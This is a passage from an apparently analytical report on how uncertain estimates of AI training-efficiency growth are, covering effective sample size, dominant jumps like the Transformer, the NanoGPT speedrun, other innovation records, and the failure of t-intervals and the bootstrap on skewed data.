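A relative standard error of 75 per cent describes how much the total would vary if the same process could run again from 2012. Gundlach's total is 0.74 log units a year, or a factor of 2.1. One standard error is 0.55 log units a year, so the range within one standard error of the total is a factor of 1.2 to 3.6 a year. This range is not a reliable confidence interval, because the distribution of such totals is strongly skewed when there are few effective observations.

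The estimate of r has the same relative error if analysts know the growth of research input exactly. An estimate of 1 from this series would have a standard error of about 0.75, not counting error in measuring the gains. That is too large to tell whether research returns make progress accelerate or let it slow down.

### Why more frequent data do not help

Under the model above, 132 monthly figures are no more informative about the average rate than 11 yearly figures. The average rate is the total log gain divided by the length of the period, and dividing the period more finely changes neither.

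The usual formula for the standard error of an average confirms this. Suppose each of Gundlach's three log gains arrived all at once in a different year, with no progress in between. The standard error is then 72 per cent of the average when calculated from the 11 yearly increments, and 75 per cent when calculated from the 132 monthly ones. The monthly series has twelve times as many observations, but most of them are zeros, and the jumps are further from the smaller monthly average. These effects almost exactly cancel the benefit of a larger sample.

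More models reduce measurement error. If each published result is a noisy measurement of the state of the art, averaging 200 of them gives a better estimate of how efficient software was in a given year. It gives no further information about how often an improvement like the Transformer occurs. A regression on 231 models can therefore measure past progress fairly precisely and still give a poor estimate of the average rate of the underlying process.

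Scale-dependent innovations can make frequent data misleading. Suppose half of the Transformer's log gain had arrived at once and the other half in equal monthly parts over the next six years, as training runs grew. An analyst who treated every monthly increment as an independent event would calculate an effective sample size of 5.8 instead of 1.8, even though the increments all depend on the same discovery.

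A longer record would help, but slowly. The expected number of innovations is proportional to the length of the record, so the relative variance is inversely proportional to it. Reducing the relative standard error to 25 per cent requires 16 effective observations, which would take almost a century to collect at a rate of 1.8 every 11 years. Comparable series from other fields might supply the missing observations sooner, if their innovations have a similar distribution of sizes.

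### Jumps that have not yet happened

The formula uses only the jumps in the record, and this can make a quiet period look far more informative than it is.

In a hypothetical field, twofold improvements arrive about 12 times in 11 years, and a discovery with a log gain of 6, about the size of the Transformer's, arrives once every 30 years on average. An 11-year record has a 69 per cent chance of containing no such discovery. An analyst whose record contains only the typical 12 twofold improvements would calculate an effective sample size of 12 and a relative standard error of 29 per cent. With the rare discoveries included, the true figures are 5.8 and 41 per cent. The analyst would also underestimate the average rate of progress by about a fifth.

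The problem is worse if log gains are heavy-tailed. If their tail index, the exponent that determines how fast the probability of extreme values falls, is below 2, E[J²] is infinite. The sum of squares from any finite record is still finite, but estimates of E[J²] based on it do not converge to a finite value as the record grows.

The estimated relative standard error is also biased in very small samples. It can never exceed 100 per cent, because the calculated effective sample size is never less than 1, but the true relative standard error can. The bias arises because the denominator of the relative variance is the square of the observed total, which on average exceeds the square of the expected total by exactly the variance of the total. Subtracting the estimated variance from the denominator removes the bias in the denominator and changes the relative variance from 1/n_eff to 1/(n_eff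 − 1). For Gundlach's figures, this raises the relative standard error from 75 to about 110 per cent. Neither figure is precise with so few jumps, but the comparison suggests that 75 per cent is not too pessimistic.

The result also depends on what counts as one innovation. If the Transformer had consisted of two equal advances that researchers found independently, the effective sample size would be 3.3. But Hoffmann's team corrected a scaling rule for Transformers, so one could argue that the correction and the Transformer are a single event, which would lower the effective sample size to 1.3. The choice depends on whether one advance could have arrived without the other, and this often has to be judged from the historical record because efficiency data can't show it.

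### When a large jump makes the next one rarer

The formula also assumes that a jump does not affect later jumps. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum proposed a model in which it does. Researchers draw ideas at random and keep only the best one so far, which becomes harder to beat as it improves. Kortum proposed the model to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

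The first idea is the best so far. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of record-breaking ideas among n ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which for large n is about ln n + 0.58. A hundred ideas produce about five records on average, and ten thousand produce about ten.

In the earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum shows which distribution of ideas leads to steady growth. The average proportional improvement must stay the same as technology advances, and he requires the whole distribution of improvements to stay the same too. Only the Pareto distribution meets this requirement. With a suitable choice of units, the chance that an idea has efficiency above a is:

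P(efficiency > a) = a^(−α)

Here α is the tail index of the efficiency of ideas. The log gain of each new record then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The efficiency of ideas can therefore be heavy-tailed while the log gains between records have a finite variance.

#### Why r equals 1/α

Measure cumulative research M by the number of ideas it is expected to produce. Ideas with efficiency above a then arrive M a^(−α) times on average. The best idea has an efficiency of a or less only if no such idea has arrived, and for a Poisson process the probability of this is:

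P(A ≤ a) = exp(−M a^(−α))

Taking logarithms of efficiency separates the effect of research from luck:

ln A = (ln M + ε) / α

The term ε represents luck. For large M, it follows a Gumbel distribution that does not depend on M, with variance π²/6, or about 1.64. Apart from luck, efficiency is therefore proportional to M^(1/α). Doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/α), so r = 1/α.

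The Jones law of motion gives the same answer. M increases at rate I, the current research input, so the growth rate of A = M^(1/α) is I/(αM), which equals (1/α) A^(−α) I. This is the Jones law with θ = 1/α, β = α and λ = 1, so λ/β is again 1/α.

An r above 1 thus requires α below 1, which makes the average efficiency of ideas infinite. Kortum assumes that α is above 1 and reports that econometric estimates of what this report calls r are generally below 0.1. Those estimates are for industrial research, but they are far below the values near 1 that forecasters use for AI software.

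#### The error of an end-to-end estimate

Suppose that cumulative research rises K-fold. An analyst estimates r by dividing the total log gain over the period by ln K. Substituting the equation for ln A at both ends gives:

estimated r = (1/α) × [1 + (ε₂ − ε₁) / ln K]

If K is large, nearly all the ideas that could hold the final record arrived during the period, so luck in the final record is almost independent of luck in the starting record. Their variances then add up to π²/3, or about 3.29, which gives a standard deviation of 1.81 and a relative standard error of about 1.8/ln K.

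The approximation is good because the best idea at the start has only a 1/K chance of still being the best at the end. An exact calculation, which allows for that chance, shows that the estimate is right on average and gives a relative standard error of 38.7 per cent at K = 100. The approximate formula gives 39.4 per cent. The table compares the exact values with those for independent jumps of the same average number and sizes:

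| Increase in cumulative research | Expected number of records | Error in Kortum's model | Error if jumps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 70% | 93% |
| 100-fold | 4.6 | 39% | 66% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.9 | 26% | 54% |
| 10,000-fold | 9.2 | 20% | 47% |

Independent jumps with exponential log gains have a relative variance of 2/ln K, so their relative error shrinks only as 1/√(ln K). In Kortum's model, the next record is harder to achieve after a lucky early jump and easier after a run of small ones, so the effects of luck stop accumulating. At K = 100, the inverse of the relative variance is 6.7 in Kortum's model, compared with 2.3 for independent jumps.

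#### Does the model fit AI software?

If research input tripled every year from 2012 to 2023, cumulative research would have risen about 177,000-fold. Under Kortum's model, the relative error of r would then be only 15 per cent. This is the best theoretical reason to think the effective sample size of 1.8 is too low.

The Transformer's gain is improbably large under this model, however. Dividing Gundlach's total log gain of 8.13 by the logarithm of 177,000 gives an r of 0.67, which in this model is also the average log gain of a record. The Transformer's log gain of 5.86 is nearly nine times that average. With about 12 records expected over the period, the chance of at least one that large is about 1 in 500. This is an imperfect test, because part of the Transformer's gain came from larger training runs rather than from the idea itself. Still, a process that produces such a dominant jump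 is probably not the one this model describes, which gives an error of 15 per cent.

Kortum also had a reason to ignore luck that does not apply to a single AI series. The economy in his model contains a continuous range of products, each with its own search for better ideas, so good and bad luck average out. A language model series follows one product, or at most a few closely related ones.

Large jumps also may not make later ones rarer. *Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching text, notes that in the basic search model a constant number of researchers would innovate less and less often, because they keep drawing from the same pool of ideas. It suggests that researchers learn from the current best technology and aim their search higher. If the worst idea they consider improves in proportion to the current best, innovations keep arriving at a constant rate, and the jumps are independent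 again.

A major innovation can even make others more likely by opening up new problems to work on. Jumps would then cluster, and the total would vary more than the formula implies. Independence is therefore a middle case, and the efficiency series are too short to show in which direction the assumption fails.

### A different loss of information

Erdil and colleagues also use the term "effective sample size". They count their 67 annual figures on US productivity as only about three for estimating the exponents β and λ separately. The cause in their case is multicollinearity, meaning that research input and efficiency are closely correlated. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the two multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ². Their ρ is 0.974, so the factor is 0.051.

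When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full law, they estimated β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. They repeated the fit on 100 resampled datasets, and among the 94 in which λ was positive, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06. Errors in the two exponents largely cancel in their ratio, r, because the data are consistent with both being high or both being low.

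Dominant jumps affect r directly because they make the growth rate of efficiency uncertain. This would be true even if research input and efficiency were uncorrelated. It would also be true if an analyst knew λ exactly, although knowing λ would largely solve the multicollinearity problem.

The two problems also need different data. Separating β from λ requires periods in which research input changes course while efficiency does not, such as after a sudden cut in funding. Such periods would help little with a series in which one innovation accounts for 72 per cent of the log gain. The only remedy there is to observe more large innovations.

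## Whether large jumps are typical: evidence from other records of innovation

Language models have had too few large innovations for us to tell how innovation sizes are distributed. Other fields have longer or more detailed records, including a public training contest, optimisation software, video games, patents and older technologies. These records seem to conflict, partly because people use "large jumps" to mean three different things.

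### Lumpy, heavy-tailed and discontinuous progress

Progress is lumpy if a few innovations supply most of the total log gain. Lumpiness in this sense describes one history, and it can arise simply because there were few innovations. Among the five image-recognition networks that held the record after AlexNet, the two largest gains supplied 63 per cent of the total. That share is unsurprising, since the two largest of five draws from an exponential distribution supply 71 per cent of their total on average.

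Heavy tails are a property of the process that generates innovations. They make extreme gains much more likely than an exponential distribution would, but a short record may still contain none.

Progress is discontinuous in time if it arrives in sudden steps far above the previous trend. The Transformer made progress in language models lumpy, but much of its measured gain arrived gradually as training runs grew. Conversely, many small innovations can take effect all at once. A commenter on a post by the economist Robin Hanson gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. The many improvements it depended on produced no explosion individually, but together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

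As in Kortum's model, gain factors can be heavy-tailed even when log gains are not. If the gain factor G of an innovation follows a Pareto distribution with tail index α, its log gain J = ln G exceeds j exactly when G exceeds e^j:

P(J > j) = P(G > e^j) = (e^j)^(−α) = e^(−αj)

This is an exponential distribution, so the effective sample size is about half the number of innovations, as in Bohm and Zech's example. The result holds for any α. With α = 1, one innovation in a hundred has a gain factor of 100 or more and the average gain factor is infinite, but forty such innovations still have an effective sample size of about twenty.

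Heavy-tailed log gains require a far more extreme distribution of gain factors. If log gains had a tail index of 1.5, gains above 10,000-fold would be only 2.8 times rarer than gains above 100-fold, compared with 100 times rarer under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed public record of progress in training language models comes from the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a fixed loss on web text in the least time. They may change almost anything except the stream of training text (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*).

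In April 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) classified the 77 training-time records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR used an AI coding assistant to help judge how original each idea was and where it came from.

Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as upgrading a software library or adapting a known technique, supplied a factor of about 21, or 89 per cent of the log gain. Deep ideas and breakthroughs supplied the other 11 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the opposite for language models since 2012, with 88 per cent of the gain coming from two major innovations.

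Much of the contest's early progress came from catching up with existing research. Ideas imported directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones.

A later copy of *Modded-NanoGPT* lists the times of the first 41 records, up to October 2025. After changes to the rules and software, the organisers re-timed record 21 at 3.014 minutes instead of 2.933. Measuring record 22 against the new time gives 40 gains, of which these were the largest:

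| Record | Main change | Gain | Log gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes to the model's design and starting values | 1.47 | 0.38 | 13% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, new representation of word order | 1.43 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 12 | Faster attention software, longer inputs | 1.43 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, other tuning | 1.32 | 0.28 | 9% |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimiser | 1.26 | 0.23 | 8% |
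| Other 35 | | 3.9 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Total | | 19.7 | 2.98 | 100% |

The effective sample size for all 40 gains is 13.9, and the relative standard error is 27 per cent. The series is much less lumpy than the history of language models, which has an effective sample size of about two.

The remaining 36 records cut the time from 2.345 to 1.43 minutes, a gain of 0.49 log units. The effective sample size for the whole series would be 13.7 if that gain had come from one jump, and 18.9 if it had come in tiny steps. The true value is probably near the top of this range, because even the larger late gains were modest. For example, one idea that METR rated deep, a new way of representing pairs of tokens, was the main part of a record that saved 5.6 seconds (ClassicLarry 2026, *New Record*), a log gain of only about 0.05.

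The 40 gains have an effective sample size of 13.9, which is less than half the number of gains, the share that an exponential distribution implies. The main reason is that gains became smaller over time. The first 20 log gains averaged 0.137, and the next 20 averaged 0.013. Taken separately, the two groups have effective sample sizes of 11.8 and 12.7, above the 10.5 or so that 20 exponential draws would typically give, so neither group shows any sign of heavy tails.

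The result depends moderately on what counts as one innovation. Records 3, 4 and 6 all introduced or improved Muon. Treating them as one innovation with a log gain of 0.49 lowers the effective sample size from 13.9 to 11.2. Splitting record 5 into four equal innovations instead raises it to 16.8.

How ideas reach the record can matter much more. The contest has a second track for a model of 350 million parameters, whose baseline was 5.8 hours. The next record was 29.3 minutes, because contestants scaled up what they had already learned on the smaller model. This step accounts for 93 per cent of the log gain up to April 2025, and the series has an effective sample size of 1.15. An analyst who saw only the second track might infer a single enormous invention, although the step combined eight months of smaller ones.

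#### Gundlach's analysis

In a separate analysis, Gundlach (*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*) estimated how many arithmetic operations each record needed. Nearly all of the speedup came from reducing that number. Other improvements, such as better use of the chips, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Architecture changes contributed the most when he used an AI model to sort the records by type.

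Gundlach estimates from contest data that the efficiency of training models like GPT-2 rose 1.61-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. His team's earlier experiments covered 2012 to 2023, and from them he interpolates a similar rate of 1.58-fold a year for training runs of about 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the earlier period includes the switch to Transformers. For 2019 to 2023, which both analyses cover, the estimated total gain is 2.85-fold from the experiments and 6.77-fold from the contest data.

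He suspects that some contest gains do not transfer to larger models, but also that the experiments missed some innovations. Even if the whole discrepancy consisted of small innovations that the experiments missed, adding it to the 2023 total for language models would raise the effective sample size only from 1.8 to about 2.2.

Gundlach also notes that most records in the second track improved on the previous one by a modest factor, which he thinks supports the view that a few great algorithms drive efficiency. The modest gains alone do not support that view, since we would also expect them if many small improvements drove progress. His argument depends on the comparison with the Transformer, whose gain was far larger than any in the contest.

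#### What the contest leaves out

The contest began with a Transformer, and its model has stayed small. An innovation that becomes valuable only in large training runs would therefore help little or not at all. Gundlach finds no clear case of a strongly scale-dependent innovation among the records. This is weak evidence of how often such innovations occur, because another one as important as the Transformer could go unnoticed if it did not help in a run of a few minutes.

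Some gains in the contest are specific to small models, and Jordan concedes that certain methods are unlikely to work at scale. He tested the October 2024 version on a model of 1.5 billion parameters and matched a baseline on a standard benchmark for $233 instead of $576, which cut the cost by a factor of 2.5. By then, training the small model had become 3.4 to 3.8 times faster. Part of the difference may come from comparing benchmark scores for the large model and loss for the small one.

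The rules also exclude progress in data. In January 2025 one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by changing how the text was split into tokens. The official record was then 2.99 minutes, but the organisers did not count the faster run.

Training time is a noisy measure of efficiency, especially for the latest records. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a new record of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds. The previous record's code took 81.8 seconds on the official machine but 85.9 seconds on another provider's hardware, a difference about seven times the new gain. The team tried a couple of dozen approaches, most of which made training worse, and the list of records does not include such failures.

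### Records in video games and machine learning

Gains also commonly shrink in other record series. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,731 world records in 25 categories of video-game speedrunning, where players try to finish a game as fast as possible. They also collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks.

In their model, the typical improvement shrinks as a power of the number of records so far. The exponent was about −0.93 for games and −0.57 for benchmarks, so the typical tenth improvement was about an eighth as large as the first in games and about a quarter as large on benchmarks. The benchmark improvements are changes in the log odds of an error, not reductions in compute.

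Individual improvements varied widely around this trend. The logarithm of their size had a standard deviation of about 1, so a 95 per cent interval spans a factor of about 54. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most about one improvement in 50 is ten times larger than the recent norm.

Their model treats improvement sizes as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the size is normally distributed. A lognormal distribution has heavier tails than an exponential one, but its variance is finite. If the sizes had the scatter they estimate but no downward trend, the effective sample size would be a little under a third of the number of improvements.

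Erdil and Sevilla also test the idea that people search at random and keep the best result. If the number of attempts per year is constant, the waiting time between records should then grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record, but in both of their data sets it is roughly constant or grows slowly. Kortum's model of random search avoids this problem by letting research effort grow, but under that model it would take about 4 × 10^17 attempts to produce the 41 NanoGPT records, which is implausible. More likely, contestants start from the current best code and modify it.

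### Optimisation solvers and older technologies

Commercial optimisation software gives a longer record of algorithmic progress. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company behind the solver CPLEX, compared successive versions of CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007. He ran them on the same computer and the same library of mixed-integer problems, so faster hardware did not affect the result. In these problems, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send on a route.

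CPLEX became more than 29,000 times faster over eleven version-to-version steps. The largest step, the release of CPLEX 6.5 in the late 1990s, made it almost ten times faster. That step accounts for 22 per cent of the total log gain, so the effective sample size could not have been above about 9, even if the other ten steps had been equal.

The large step at CPLEX 6.5 combined many innovations, because its developers worked through a backlog of ideas that researchers had published over many years and implemented as many as they could. Like the second NanoGPT track, the CPLEX series is lumpy when measured by release and would be less lumpy if measured by idea. The chess engine Stockfish's step in 2020, by contrast, came from adopting one new component, a neural network.

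In its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 37 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that clearly produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

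These numbers show that very large jumps are possible, but not how often they occur. The researchers included trends because people had suggested they were likely to contain discontinuities, so jumps are probably more common in the sample than in technology in general.

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress also makes it look larger if that progress was slow. A doubling equals 70 years of progress at 1 per cent a year, but less than eight months if efficiency triples annually. If the Transformer's whole log gain of 5.86 had arrived at once, it would have equalled about 5 years of progress at the tripling rate. Excluding the Transformer from the decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues leaves progress of only 0.21 log units a year, and at that rate the same gain would equal 28 years.

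### The case for many small improvements

Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements, and that computer science and AI have followed the same pattern so far. He is arguing against the idea that one AI project could suddenly move far ahead of the rest, which he thinks depends mainly on AI progress being unusually lumpy. He sees no good reason to expect that it will be.

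Hanson proposed citations as a test. If AI research were lumpier than other research, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. But once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distributions for most disciplines lie on the same curve. Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to follow it too. He later acknowledged that the test could fail if citations depend on how a paper ranks within its field, because the distribution would then look the same however unequal the underlying advances were.

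The NanoGPT speedrun supports Hanson's view of ordinary engineering progress, since shallow and moderate ideas supplied most of the gain. The citation evidence is weaker because the common curve is approximately lognormal, and under such a curve a small minority of papers can receive most of the citations. Similar curves would imply that AI research is about as unequal as other research, but both could still be very unequal.

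In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable tenth in each set accounted for between 48 and 93 per cent of its total financial returns. They concluded that even a large portfolio of projects could not remove most of the uncertainty about the total return.

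Suppose the value of inventions follows a lognormal distribution. If the most valuable tenth of inventions holds 48 per cent of the total value, the effective sample size is between a fourth and a fifth of the number of inventions. If that tenth holds 93 per cent, the effective sample size is about one two-thousandth of the number of inventions, so the total value from thousands of projects could depend on a few of them.

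This does not refute Hanson, because the most valuable tenth of inventions across a whole economy may include thousands of separate advances, and random differences in their value largely average out. Training efficiency for language models is a narrow field with far fewer innovations, so the same inequality in their value leaves much more uncertainty about the total improvement.

Financial value is also a poor substitute for log gain. A modest improvement in a large market can earn more than a huge one in a small market. For a buyer who needs a fixed amount of computation, a tenfold efficiency gain cuts the cost by 90 per cent and a hundredfold gain cuts it by 99 per cent. The hundredfold gain saves this buyer only a tenth more, although its log gain is twice as large.

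### Why a dozen innovations cannot identify the distribution

Suppose that log gains follow a lognormal distribution with the scatter that Erdil and Sevilla estimated for benchmarks. Each innovation then adds, on average, only about 0.087 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the lognormal and an exponential distribution with the same mean. Twelve innovations add 1.04, so they typically favour the lognormal by less than 3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 35 innovations.

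The choice of distribution matters most for gains larger than any in the record. A log gain ten times the average has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 under the exponential distribution and 1 in 270 under the lognormal. Both fit the dozen known innovations reasonably well, but a forecaster who picks the wrong one could misjudge how often such a gain occurs by a factor of about 80.

Estimating the tail index directly would be too imprecise to solve the problem. The usual method, the Hill estimator, has a relative standard error of about 1/√k when it uses k extreme values. Even if all twelve innovations came from the tail, an estimate of 2 would have an approximate 95 per cent interval of 0.9 to 3.1. The variance is finite only if the tail index is above 2, so the data could not show whether it is. If only the four largest innovations came from the tail, the same estimate would have a standard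 error of 1.

The absence of jumps is also weak evidence. If one innovation in fifty were a large jump, even a record of 40 innovations would contain no large jumps 45 per cent of the time. Hanson makes a similar point about a single large success, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which he compares to one large earthquake that should not much change our estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He would take two large AI advances in a row as stronger evidence.

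Combining records from several fields would provide more observations, but the records would have to measure comparable things. A solver release can contain dozens of ideas, a contest record one or several, and a patent only part of one. Even within the NanoGPT speedrun, largely the same ideas gave an effective sample size of about 12 on the small model and 1.15 on the larger one.

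## Why ordinary confidence intervals fail on such series

Analysts cannot tell from a dozen innovations how often very large jumps occur, but they still need an error bar for the average growth rate, and the standard choice is the t-interval. A 95 per cent t-interval should contain the true average 95 per cent of the time, but on a short series with rare jumps it can miss in a third of cases. If the series happens to contain no large jump, the estimated average is too low and the interval is also too narrow, so the estimate looks precise when it is wrong.

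### What a t-interval assumes

An analyst with n annual increments first calculates their average x̄ and their standard deviation s. The 95 per cent t-interval is then:

x̄ ± t* × s/√n

The term s/√n is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t* is 2.26 for ten observations, compared with 1.96 if the analyst knew the true standard deviation.

The interval is exact if the increments are independent draws from one normal distribution. For other distributions with finite variance, it becomes accurate as the sample grows, because the average becomes approximately normal and s approaches the true standard deviation. Müller (2020) points out in *A More Robust t-Test* that heavy tails slow both processes.

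With normal data, x̄ and s are also independent of each other, so a sample with a low average is no more likely than any other to have a small standard error. This isn't true of skewed data, where a record that happens to contain no jumps has both a low average and a small standard error.

### A ten-year example

Suppose efficiency grows by 0.3 log units in an ordinary year, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each year also has an independent 10 per cent chance of a jump of 4 log units, a factor of about 55. Jumps add 0.4 log units a year on average, so the true mean is 0.7, which is a doubling every year.

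An analyst measures ten years of this process without error. The t-interval then depends almost entirely on how many jumps those years contain:

| Jumps in ten years | Probability | Typical average | Typical 95% interval | Contains 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.3 | 0.23 to 0.37 | No |
| 1 | 39% | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 19% | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 6% | 1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 | Yes |
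| 4 | 1% | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.4 | Yes |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 2.3 or more | above 0.7 | No |

The probability of a decade without a jump is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. The interval therefore contains the true mean about 65 per cent of the time instead of 95. In almost all of the misses, the true mean is above the interval.

A decade without jumps also looks well behaved. If research input had grown by 0.7 log units a year, the true r would be 1, but the analyst would estimate 0.43, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.53 that wrongly excludes 1.

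Checking the data first would not prevent this mistake. Montgomery College's *Robustness of procedures* gives the common textbook rule of avoiding t-intervals with fewer than 15 observations if the data are clearly skewed or contain outliers. Ten ordinary years have no clear skew or outliers, so they pass this check even though their interval misses the true value. The check would instead reject a sample with one jump, whose interval contains the true value.

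With 20 years of data, the interval contains the true mean about 88 per cent of the time, and with 40 years about 91 per cent. The improvement is slow because the interval narrows as the record grows. After 40 years, a record with only one jump gives an interval that lies entirely below 0.7, so it also misses the true mean.

Short series also understate the mean more often than they overstate it, but the overstatements can be much larger. Ten-year averages are about 0.4 too low in 35 per cent of cases and at least 0.4 too high in 26 per cent. Of five-year records, 59 per cent contain no jump and understate the mean, while the rest overstate it by at least 0.4. Making jumps rarer has a similar effect to shortening the record. If jumps were twice as large and half as common, the true mean would still be 0.7, but 60 per cent of decades would contain no jump. Another 9 per cent would contain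 two or more and average at least 1.9.

Skewness causes more of this trouble than heavy tails do. Müller simulated how often a t-test at the 5 per cent level wrongly rejects the true mean, which is also how often a 95 per cent interval misses it. With 50 observations from a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution, the rate was 4.7 per cent. He also used a distribution similar to the example here, in which 95 per cent of values come from a narrow normal distribution and 5 per cent from a skewed one with a long upper tail. The rate was then 18.8 per cent with 50 observations and still 9.6 per cent with 500.

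Milder skewness distorts tests less at the usual 5 per cent significance level but can matter a great deal at stricter levels. Course notes from Saint Louis University report a simulation that drew samples of 20 from a moderately skewed distribution. The test wrongly rejected the true mean 7 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level and 0.75 per cent of the time at the 0.1 per cent level.

### If one jump supplies all the progress

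Suppose that a series has n increments, of which one is a jump of size J and the rest are zero. The average is J/n. The squared deviations from the average add up to:

J² − n(J/n)² = J²(n − 1)/n

Dividing by n − 1 gives s² = J²/n, so the standard error s/√n is J/n. To test whether the true mean could be zero, an analyst divides the average by its standard error:

t = (J/n) / (J/n) = 1

The t-statistic is exactly 1 for any jump size J and any number of periods n. A twofold gain and a millionfold gain give the same result, and so do annual and monthly data. The usual threshold for significance is about 2, so the test can never reject the hypothesis of no progress.

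This conclusion is absurd if efficiency cannot fall, because a single positive increment proves that the mean is above zero. The t-test does not use this constraint and treats large falls as just as likely as large rises.

Now let every year also contribute steady progress b. The average rises to b + J/n and the standard error stays the same, so:

t = 1 + nb/J

In the ten-year example with one jump, t is 1 + 3/4 = 1.75, ignoring the small variation between ordinary years. If the jump were 40 instead of 4, t would fall to 1.08. A larger discovery makes the statistical evidence for progress look weaker. The notes from Saint Louis University show the same limit by adding one observation, equal to 10,000, to a sample of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution. In 10,000 repetitions, the test never rejected a mean of zero, even at the 10 per cent level.

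When a series has several jumps and many small intervals, its t-statistic is close to the square root of the effective sample size. The t-statistic is about 1.3 for the decomposition of language-model progress by Gundlach and colleagues.

### If the variance is infinite

The jumps in the ten-year example are all the same size, so the variance is finite and the t-interval eventually becomes accurate. This is no longer guaranteed if log gains have a tail index α between 1 and 2, because their mean is then finite but their variance is infinite.

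The ordinary central limit theorem implies that the typical error in a sum of n independent increments grows as n^(1/2). The generalised version covers power-law tails with α below 2, for which the error grows as n^(1/α). The sum then approaches a stable distribution, one of a family that includes the normal. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Conditionally Heteroscedastic Models* (2012) states the theorem for tails of this form, and *Stable distributions* (2011) gives the general conditions for it.

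Dividing the sum by n gives the error of the average:

typical error ∝ n^(1/α) / n = n^(1/α − 1)

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as much data:

| Tail index α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | 4 times |
| 1.75 | 5 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times |

Errors shrink so slowly because the largest of n increments also grows roughly as n^(1/α). One increment can therefore dominate the error no matter how long the record gets.

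The t-statistic rescales the data, but this does not solve the problem. Logan, Mallows and colleagues show in *Limit Distributions of Self-normalized Sums* that closely related ratios still converge to a limiting distribution when α is below 2, but its shape depends on α. An analyst would therefore need to know the tail index α to choose the right multiplier.

When α is below 1, even the mean is infinite. Fiorio, Hajivassiliou and Phillips (2010), in *Bimodal t-ratios*, find that the distribution of t-statistics can have two peaks when the data lack finite moments. The calculation above suggests why. If one observation is much larger in magnitude than the rest, t must be close to 1 or −1, depending on that observation's sign.

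Log gains cannot have infinite variance, because their total is bounded. A training run of 10^25 FLOP cannot shrink below a single operation, which limits the total log gain to about 58. But until a record contains jumps near this limit, its average behaves much as it would if the limit did not exist.

### Resampling the same ten years

Analysts often use the bootstrap when they do not trust the normal distribution. They draw ten values at random from the ten observed ones, allowing repeats, and average them. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range of the middle 95 per cent of those averages as the confidence interval.

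The method fails on a decade without jumps because resampling cannot produce a jump that is not in the data. The interval is again narrow and centred on 0.3.

With one jump in the record, each resample has a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of omitting it. Another 39 per cent of resamples contain it once, and the rest contain it two or more times. The resampled averages form separate clusters around 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and so on, and the bootstrap interval runs from just under 0.3 to about 1.5. It improves on the t-interval by excluding negative growth, but over all possible decades it contains the true mean only about 64 per cent of the time.

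More refined versions of the bootstrap resample the t-statistic instead of the average. In Müller's simulation with 50 observations, they lowered the error rate only slightly, from 18.8 per cent to about 18. He also proves that this kind of bootstrap is no real improvement on the t-test, even in large samples, if the data have a power-law upper tail with an index between 2 and 3.

When the variance is infinite, collecting more data does not fix the problem. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution then has a random limit, so two analysts with equally large samples from the same process would still get different error distributions. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, traced this behaviour to a small number of extreme values in each sample. According to *Necessary Conditions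 for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989), even a very mild form of the bootstrap needs a finite variance to work for almost every sequence of data.

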